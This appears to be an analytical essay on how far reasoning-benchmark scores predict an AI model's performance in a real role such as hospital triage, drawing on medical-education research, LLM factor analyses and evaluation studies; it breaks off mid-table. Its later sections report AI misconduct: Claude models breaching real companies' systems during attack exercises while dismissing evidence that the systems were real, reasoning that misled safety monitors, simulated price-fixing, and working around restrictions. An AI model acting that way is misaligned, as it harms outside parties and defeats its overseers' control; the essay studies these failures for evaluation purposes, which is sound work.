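In the 1960s, examiners began to test clinical reasoning with *patient management problems*, which simulated a case on paper. As van der Vleuten and Schuwirth explain in *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* (2019), the examinee read a patient's first complaint and worked through the case one decision at a time. Examiners scored every decision and treated the total as a measure of reasoning ability.

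The scores did not follow the pattern expected if they measured a skill. Experts who worked through the same problem chose different routes and disagreed about how much credit each decision deserved. *Assessing Clinical Reasoning* (Thampy, Willert and Ramani, 2019) reports that experienced clinicians did not always outscore juniors. This may be because giving credit for each sensible action favours a thorough junior over an expert who goes straight to the decisive test. Scores on one problem also barely predicted scores on another, a finding known as *case specificity*. The correlations were about 0.1 to 0.2, and at 0.15, performance on one case accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in performance on another. Later work suggested that the problems mostly tested knowledge, and examiners gradually stopped using them.

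In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues watched physicians and students interview simulated patients while thinking aloud. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reports that physicians formed one or a few hypotheses early in the meeting, then gathered information to confirm or refute them. Elstein's team called this the *hypothetico-deductive method* and hoped that schools could teach it, but medical students already used it. Experts did better because they knew more about the disease in question and so had better hypotheses. Performance on one case did not predict performance on another, and later studies found this even within the same specialty.

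An examiner who scored only whether people followed the hypothetico-deductive method would therefore have had trouble telling experts from students. A rubric for a language model could have the same weakness if it rewards listing and testing hypotheses regardless of how good they are.

The idea of a general method came partly from computer science. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018) traces it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who believed that people solve problems with strategies that do not depend on the subject. They recorded people thinking aloud and wrote programs that reproduced the steps, but each recording reflected the particular problem being solved. At McMaster University in Canada, the neurologist Howard Barrows argued that medical schools could teach the reasoning process itself. He warned that more precise knowledge might narrow the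 range of hypotheses a student considered. Between 1977 and 1984, McMaster rebuilt its curriculum around solving patient cases. In 1993, after many of its students had failed the national medical examination, it replaced that curriculum with one that put more weight on content. The examination partly tested knowledge, so the failures do not prove that the students reasoned badly.

### How many cases a test needs

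Examiners can still get a dependable score by averaging over many cases. If r is the average correlation between scores on two cases, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k cases:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Reliability here is the correlation to expect between the averages on two tests of the same length and kind. With r = 0.15, ten cases give a reliability of 0.64. To find the number needed for 0.8, a common target, rearrange the formula:

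k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) = (0.8 × 0.85) / (0.15 × 0.2) ≈ 22.7.

The test therefore needs about 23 cases. It would need 36 if r were 0.1, and 16 if r were 0.2.

A newer computer-based test of diagnosis seems to face much the same problem. Thampy and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 of its scenarios, taking three hours, would give a reliability of 0.7. That implies a correlation of about 0.13 between scenarios. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 26 scenarios and more than five hours. Time matters less with a language model, which can work through hundreds of cases overnight, so the hospital's main difficulty is choosing the right mixture of cases.

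A test can have a reliable average score even if it measures unrelated skills. Suppose a test has 12 heart cases and 12 abdominal cases. Scores on two cases from the same field correlate at 0.3, and scores on cases from different fields do not correlate at all. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.14, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.80. Candidates would get similar totals on another test with the same mixture. But a candidate's skill with heart cases does not predict their skill with abdominal cases, so the total would be a poor guide for a hospital that treats only one of the two.

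Weak correlations between cases don't disprove a general skill either. Such a skill might contribute a little to performance on every case, while knowledge of the particular disease contributes a lot. To separate these possibilities, an examiner has to compare correlations within one kind of task with correlations between different kinds. In research that Thampy and colleagues describe, candidates interviewed a simulated patient, wrote up their reasoning and presented the case aloud. Their marks on the three tasks correlated poorly, even though all three concerned the same patient.

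### The general factor in language models

A language model that beats another at coding will usually beat it at mathematics too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on a set of benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Averaging could explain why these figures are far higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 found in medicine. A patient management problem is one case, while a benchmark score is usually an average over many questions, and averages of 23 similar patient cases would also correlate at about 0.8. The small drop in correlation when the subject changes is more striking.

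In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were all positively correlated, and proposed a *general factor* behind them. Researchers can look for one in language models as follows. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescale every column to have the same average and spread. Next they look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. This sum is the *first principal component*. If it accounts for most of the variance, a single number summarizes the table well. When each of K benchmarks correlates with every other at r, its share is

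(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With four benchmarks, the share is 92.5 per cent if r is 0.9, and 25 per cent if the benchmarks are unrelated.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis, a closely related method, to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They compared the factors with those random data would produce and kept only one. It accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it, with a loading above 0.76. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent in people.

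The size of the factor depends on which benchmarks go into the table. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured only about half the variance in the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks. A second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five, including GPT-5, all came from OpenAI.

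Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The difference matters to the hospital because developers may never have trained a model to rank thirty patients for four beds, but in a deep world the model could be good at it anyway.

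Haznitrama and colleagues also found a test that the general factor does not cover. They gave ten models puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern, a kind psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. In another test, a search for hidden tokens, adding a text description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989 out of 1, although the text added no information about the state of the search.

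Even the answer format affected accuracy. When the models had to write an answer to a text puzzle instead of choosing one from a list, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 54.0 to 60.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56.0 to 38.5 per cent. A model that reasons well from typed notes may do worse when the heart tracing arrives as an image, and a test that uses only typed notes would not detect this.

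### Choosing among models of the same age

Most of these correlations come from pooling models released over several years. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly even if neither helps to choose between the models on sale today.

| Model | Released | Diagnosis score | Queue-ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Last year | 30 | 40 |
| B | Last year | 35 | 35 |
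| C | Last year | 40 | 30 |
| D | This year | 60 | 70 |
| E | This year | 65 | 65 |
| F | This year | 70 | 60 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.86 across all six models, but −1 within each year. If a hospital relied on the pooled figure and bought whichever of this year's models was best at diagnosis, it would get the one that was worst at ranking the queue.

Epoch AI found that models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, but it warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

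Krakauer split models by release date and calculated the first component separately for each period. The scores came from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
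| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall from 92 to 64 per cent to the arrival of models specialized in reasoning. However, the last period includes only four models, so one unusual model could produce much of the change. Scores on the older benchmarks were also nearing their maximum, which left little variation to correlate. The table gives reason to doubt that the general factor is fixed, but does not show that it is disappearing.

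A second analysis used 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark had risen over time, then correlated how far models were above or below those trends. This adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90 to 77 per cent. Release date explains some of the general factor, but a model above the trend on one benchmark was usually above it on the others. This is better evidence than the four-model figure that the factor has some use for comparing models released around the same time. However, the sample mixes large and small models, and a hospital would probably consider only the large ones.

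Krakauer also removed the first component. In what remained, competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with coding, while most other pairs correlated negatively. Krakauer sees this as a sign of specialized abilities beneath the general one. The negative correlations are weak evidence for this, because subtracting a nearly equal-weighted average of five scores makes the remainders sum to roughly zero. Their correlations must then average about −0.25, and the observed average was −0.24. The positive pairs are more informative, since the arithmetic does not determine which pairs stay positive.

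Even a perfect correlation between scores on two tasks shows only that the models fall in the same order on both. The model that is best at diagnosis could also be best at ranking the queue and still get only 40 per cent of the rankings right.

### Separating size from ability

Model size could also make unrelated abilities rise together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It reached 0.93 for two tasks that require recalling details from a list, and fell to 0.11 for a task about sport and a task about who is lying. Kearns then predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlated the prediction errors, which lowered the average correlation to 0.48.

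A correlation of 0.48 is moderate, so size does not explain everything the tasks have in common. A model is also more likely to do well on one task and badly on another than it would be if the correlation were 0.64. If the hospital's candidates are all about the same size, 0.48 is a better starting estimate than 0.64, though neither figure comes from medical tasks.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. A standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one dominant factor, which explained 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns's own model let size influence the abilities and assumed that scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. It gave two large factors, which explained 41 and 36 per cent. The first loaded most strongly on simple counting and reading formulas. The second loaded more strongly on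 common-sense judgement and tasks that need several deductions.

But Kearns also ran a version with the S-shaped curve and no allowance for size, which split the variance almost identically, into 41 and 37 per cent. So the curve, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A technical assumption about how scores grow can affect whether the same scores appear to reflect one ability or several.

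### Moral reasoning as a test case

*MOREBENCH* (2025) tests the inference more directly, because it scores a reasoning process and then checks whether other benchmarks predict the score. In some of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to act. For example, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

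The research team recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write the rubrics. They produced 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria fall into five groups:

- **Identifying** the relevant moral considerations and assumptions.
- **Clear process**, meaning systematic reasoning with good support.
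- **Logical process**, meaning an explanation of how the considerations interact and how to trade them off.
- **Helpful outcome**, meaning guidance on the available actions and what they would lead to.
- **Harmless outcome**, meaning no illegal or harmful advice.

Each criterion has a weight p from −3, for something critically detrimental, to +3, for something critically important. On the paper's description, a response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and the reverse scores 0. That amounts to

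score = 100 × Σ|pⱼ|cⱼ / Σ|pⱼ|,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has weights of +3, +2 and −3. A response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third earns 6 of the 8 available points, or 75.

Longer responses have more chances to meet criteria, so a second version of the benchmark multiplies the average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average response length in characters. A model that scores 60 with responses averaging 2,000 characters would score 30 on this version.

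The team chose the language model gpt-oss-120b as the grader over GPT-5, which was slightly more accurate in a trial but cost about 80 times as much. To check that the rubrics did not favour one conclusion, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite choices in 30 dilemmas. The two sets' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. The rubrics therefore seem to give similar credit to good reasoning whichever conclusion it supports, as a process score should.

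The team then scored the reasoning traces of 14 models from 2025 on 500 of the dilemmas. It compared these scores with the models' results on Chatbot Arena (which records users' preferences), Humanity's Last Exam (a set of hard academic questions), and tests of mathematics and coding. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, so none of the four measures was a useful predictor of a model's score on the dilemmas.

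This result compares contemporary models, as an evaluator needs to, but it covers only 14 of them. The highest correlation, 0.216, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.36 to 0.67, so a moderately strong relationship remains possible. The traces are also not strictly comparable, because the actual traces were available for open-weight models but mostly only summaries for commercial ones. If a summary leaves out a consideration, the model gets no credit for it, even if the actual trace included it.

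Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same family. The paper's explanation is that a large model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, while a small model writes out steps that happen to meet criteria. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.1's trace contained little more than an intention to give a balanced analysis, while a much smaller Qwen model worked through possible solutions and their consequences. After the correction for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

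Even within moral reasoning, competence carried over unevenly. Models satisfied between 72.0 and 85.5 per cent of the criteria for harmless outcomes, but only between 26.9 and 65.1 per cent of those for logical process. A model can satisfy a criterion about avoiding harm just by leaving something out. Scores for traces also predicted scores for final responses poorly, with a correlation of 0.21 without the correction for length and 0.47 with it, neither of which was statistically significant.

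A companion set of 150 dilemmas comes closer to testing a specified process, because the prompt names a moral theory and the rubric scores reasoning within it. The models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian ethics, which is based on duties, and 64.8 per cent on utilitarianism. They averaged 58.0 per cent on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 per cent on contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements that self-interested people would make. Models that reasoned well as utilitarians therefore did not necessarily reason as well within another theory, even on similar dilemmas.

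### Why judging arguments gives a different result

In Cooper and colleagues' study of conceptual arguments, models' skill at rating critiques followed their general capability, which seems to contradict *MOREBENCH*. But Cooper and colleagues didn't calculate a correlation with other benchmarks. They observed only that their ranking of 42 models matched expectations and other leaderboards. The models also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so the pattern could be another case of newer models being better at everything.

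That is not the whole explanation, however, because eleven models appear in both studies and all of them date from 2025.

| Model | Error in ranking critiques (lower is better) | Logical-process criteria satisfied on *MOREBENCH* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 51.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.103 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 26.9% |
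| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 33.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.131 | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking version) | 0.138 | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 28.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 50.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.154 | 54.5% |

In every family with more than one model here, the larger model ranked critiques better, but the largest model never came first in its family on the logical criteria. Ranking the models from best to worst in each column gives a rank correlation of −0.10. The studies ran some models with different settings, and eleven models are too few for a precise estimate, but the order of the models clearly differs between the two scores.

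The difference probably comes more from how the tests are scored than from their philosophical content. To rank critiques well, a model only has to produce numbers that agree with an expert's, however short its reasoning, whereas *MOREBENCH* gives credit for what the reasoning trace contains. Two tests whose names both suggest ethical reasoning can therefore favour different models.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the conceptual-arguments project, combines an enlarged dataset of 1,461 arguments with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are not their companies' highest-scoring models on the index, although they are on many other benchmarks. Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the decision-theory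 questions correctly but scored below Claude Opus 5 overall.

The hospital could find out whether skill at diagnosis predicts skill at queue ranking by testing the models it is considering on both tasks. But once it has a fair test of queue ranking, it can use that test to choose a model. It would need to rely on a correlation only for the parts of triage that it cannot test.

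## What a role requires that a reasoning test does not observe

Suppose the hospital tests its model on diagnosis and on ranking the queue, and the model does well on both. In each test, someone else has already identified the problem and gathered the facts. A triage nurse has to do that work herself throughout a night shift. The table divides her job into eight demands.

| Demand | Example in triage | Does a test of written differentials bear on it? |
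|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Working out what could explain a chest pain | Yes |
| Knowledge | Knowing what an aortic tear feels like to the patient | Yes, for the conditions in the test cases |
| Noticing a problem | Seeing that someone in the waiting room has gone grey | No, because every test case is a problem by design |
| Carrying work through | Ordering a blood test, watching for the result and changing the category | No |
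| Admitting ignorance | Telling a doctor that the notes are too thin to assign a category | Only if the marking penalizes wrong guesses |
| Working with people | Getting a frightened patient to mention the pills he took | No |
| Keeping to limits | Leaving it to a doctor to decide who can go home | No |
| Steadiness | Assessing the last patient of the night as carefully as the first | A little, if the test repeats cases |

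A model can fail to meet an untested demand because it lacks an ability or because of a *disposition*, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. Dispositions need separate evidence, since a model may reason well about what it ought to do and then do something else.

### Working with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that measured how much can go wrong between a model and its user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant. The team then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they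 had considered. Three groups, chosen at random, could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People consulting the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

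The people who used a model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

Out of every 100 cases, the models alone would have named a relevant condition in about 95. In the transcripts, they mentioned one to the user in 66 to 73, depending on the model, and the user's final answer included one in fewer than 35. So more of the drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

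Part of the earlier loss occurred because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the important symptoms, and users added more later in only seven of those. The later loss occurred partly because users had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34.0 per cent were relevant, compared with 38.7 per cent of the conditions in users' final answers, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The advice could also be inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

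Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 medical examination questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on questions about a scenario that fewer than 20 per cent of its users got right. The researchers also had language models play the patients in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. The hospital therefore can't assume that a test with simulated nurses would reveal the problems real nurses will have.

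The trial took place in 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. The participants were members of the public acting out an illness. A nurse knows which symptoms matter, so the results apply more directly to a symptom checker for patients than to a tool for hospital staff. But in a study the paper cites, even doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

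### Carrying work through

A written differential diagnosis is finished when the model has ranked the possible conditions. In triage, someone then has to order a test, notice when the result arrives, and move the patient up the queue if the result is bad.

Agents that do one part of a job well may do another part badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of how often the agents finished tasks without human help between August and mid-October. The estimated rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, the agents would complete both about 20 per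 cent of the time.

The agents also did worse on longer tasks. In October they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had risen since March, from 23 and 13 per cent, though OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. People tend to delegate work they expect an agent to manage, so the figures probably overstate how well the agents would do the whole job.

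*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete projects, collected mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The team found that detailed rubrics were often not enough to judge the work, because it could satisfy the listed items and still fall below professional standards.

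In October 2025, when models were already doing well on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anyone who judged the agents by their reasoning scores would have greatly overestimated them. But the gap has narrowed quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from better software around the models. A hospital that rejected a model because of a gap like this would need to repeat the test within months.

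The index also gives a reason not to guess which parts of a job a model will do badly. Models were no less successful on work that had taken professionals longer. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. Experienced nurses may therefore be poor judges of which part of triage a model will fail at.

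Even a perfect score on the index would leave much of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. Triage requires dealing with people and its results take time to appear, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work with either feature.

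Finished work can also pass its tests and still create trouble for whoever has to use it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave agents 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The agents' code often worked, but poor formatting, gaps in its tests or low general quality made it hard for the projects to use as it was. Orlanski found related problems in newer models over longer stretches of work, testing Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on SlopCodeBench, in which an agent keeps extending its own earlier code. Much of the code passed its tests, but Opus copied and pasted too much, Codex added needless layers, and both let single functions grow to do far too much. A triage record could deteriorate similarly, with each entry accurate but the whole too cluttered for the morning shift to follow.

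### Noticing that a problem exists

The agents in all these studies started with a problem to solve. Much of research is finding a question worth asking, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies agents' poor performance on open-ended projects as an unresolved bottleneck. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company criticized the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said the company's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

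A hospital can't infer much from either finding, because noticing that a patient has gone grey is a different ability from finding a research question. A model that receives only what nurses type, with no other information about the waiting room, will miss the patient however well it reasons. To test for noticing, the hospital could include records in which something important changes, such as blood pressure falling steadily across three routine entries, and nobody asks about it.

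### Admitting ignorance

Whether a model guesses when it does not know something depends partly on how developers score it. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points from guessing, which is positive when p is greater than c / (1 + c). If wrong answers cost nothing, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer costs four points, the model should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Many tests of reasoning use the first kind of scoring, so they give the hospital no evidence about whether a model will hold back.

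Leading models differ a great deal in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, published results on this in October and November 2026 from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions a model fails to get right and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly rather than declined.

| Model | Guessed when it did not get the answer right |
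|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. If one guesses on 59 per cent of the rest and the other on 4 per cent, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about two, though their accuracy scores are the same. The models ran at different effort settings, and declining to name an obscure fact is easier than recognizing that a patient's notes contain too little information. A low guessing rate could also come from excessive caution, since a model that passed every difficult patient to a doctor would never guess but would be little help. The hospital would have to count both wrong categories and unnecessary referrals.

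### Knowing what is right and doing it

Psychologists have long studied whether people who reason well about right and wrong also behave well. In many of these studies, which are based on Lawrence Kohlberg's work, a person says what someone facing a dilemma should do and why, and graders score the reasoning process instead of the verdict. Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed about 75 studies that compared measures of moral reasoning with behaviour, and found considerable support for a statistical relationship between the two.

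The relationship between moral reasoning and behaviour was clearest in comparisons between delinquents and other people, and weaker for honesty and altruism. Blasi found that people with higher scores were better at resisting pressure to change their moral judgements. But he found little support for the idea that the most advanced reasoners were better at resisting social pressure in their actions. Testing a model's integrity by arguing with it may therefore not show whether it would resist pressure when it acts.

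Ethics professors reason about morality for a living, but in a study published in 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists did not behave noticeably better than their colleagues across the behaviours they studied. They surveyed American ethics professors, other philosophers and professors in other fields. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is wrong, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors in other fields. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors in other fields. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students, and the ethicists were no more reliable about replying.

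Moral reasoning may still affect behaviour despite these findings. The professors could probably all reason well by ordinary standards, so differences in their reasoning would be less likely to show up in how they behaved. Ethicists may also study questions that have little to do with answering email. Still, if expertise in moral argument makes so little difference to how people behave, a high score for moral argument should not reassure an evaluator much that a model will act well.

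Language models can also fail to act on their own reasoning when nothing moral is at stake. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had models play a game with several buttons that paid out at different average rates. The prompt described a standard rule. The player takes each button's average payout so far, adds a bonus for buttons it has seldom tried, and presses the one with the highest total. Google's Gemma 2 27B worked through the rule correctly 87 per cent of the time. But even when its working was correct, it pressed the button with the best average payout so far 58 per cent of the time and the one the rule favoured only 21 per cent. A grader who read only the working would have given the model high marks, although it usually didn't press the button the rule favoured.

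A larger model has shown the same gap in a moral case. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a simulated business exercise and rationalized doing so, although it had previously called the practice unethical. This single example does not show how often a model's conduct departs from its stated views. But the hospital could look for such gaps by asking a model what it should do in a situation and later placing it in that situation without mentioning the question.

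### Keeping to limits

The most serious evidence about dispositions comes from four accidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes them. All four happened during exercises in which the models' task was to break into a simulated target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access.

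Anthropic at first thought that the models had simply believed the instructions. Its fuller assessment found that they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of the task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers made the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

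Mythos 5 could interpret what it saw. Separate copies of the model, given the same pieces of evidence in isolation and with no task to finish, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model therefore reasoned worse when the right conclusion would have meant giving up the task. A standard reasoning test cannot detect this, because no conclusion in the test would prevent the model from finishing its task. Similarly, a triage model instructed to keep waiting times down might read an ambiguous heart tracing correctly in a test but too optimistically when the department is full.

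The written reasoning made the problem harder to catch. Anthropic tested monitors that look for recklessness in a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. A grader scoring the same text for coherence might have been persuaded too.

Earlier tests had given no warning. Before release, Anthropic had found Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of the older Claude Opus 4.8. The company says it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar fault in a different exercise, which deliberately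 allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

The models in these exercises had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released models. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and in the four incidents it found no attempt to hide what the models had done. A hospital could reasonably conclude that the risk of this exact behaviour is small. But a diagnosis test would still give the hospital no evidence of what its model does when finishing a task would require breaking a rule.

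### What strong reasoning can make up for

A defender of reasoning tests could reply that these demands are not independent of reasoning. A model that reasons well can look up a drug it does not recognize, or work out which question would best distinguish two diagnoses and ask it. It can also check its own work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents on the Remote Labor Index were too optimistic about their own work, and that results improved when a second agent criticized each piece as a demanding client would. Strong reasoning can therefore make up for some gaps in knowledge and some failures to carry work through, if somebody sets up the lookup or the second check.

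The model can also help detect when waiting patients get worse if the hospital makes checking routine. Software could give the model every waiting patient's latest readings every 15 minutes and prompt it to assess whether anyone has got worse. This task is much like the test questions, although the model will still miss anything the readings do not capture.

Better reasoning helps less when the failure is on the human side. A model that reasoned better might have drawn more symptoms out of the people in the medical trial, but many of them left relevant conditions out of their answers even after the model had mentioned them. To fix that, a developer would need to change how the model presents its advice and test the change on people. Consistency is also hard to get from reasoning alone, because a model that gives opposite advice to two similar patients may have a sensible argument for each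 answer.

Better reasoning may help a model keep to limits if it breaks them only because it misunderstands them. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But a model can also use reasoning to get around a limit. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model as its best aligned so far, yet notes that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, and that its greater skill with software made it better at working around restrictions. For the most important limits, the hospital would do better to restrict what the model can do than to rely on how well it reasons, for example by using software that gives the model no way to discharge a patient.

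## How much weight a reasoning score can bear in a decision

Suppose one of the models the hospital is considering scores two standard deviations above average on a test of differential diagnosis. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2 per cent of models score that high. The probability that this model is good at running triage depends on the *validity coefficient*, which is the correlation between test scores and performance in the role, and on the share of models that are good at triage to begin with.

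### From a score to a probability

Let X be the test score and Y performance in the role, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, models with score x have an average performance of rx, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) around it. The probability that such a model exceeds a standard c is

P(Y > c | X = x) = Φ((rx − c) / √(1 − r²)),

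where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose that "good at triage" means more than one standard deviation above average, so that c = 1. About 16 per cent of all models meet this standard. For a model with x = 2, the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
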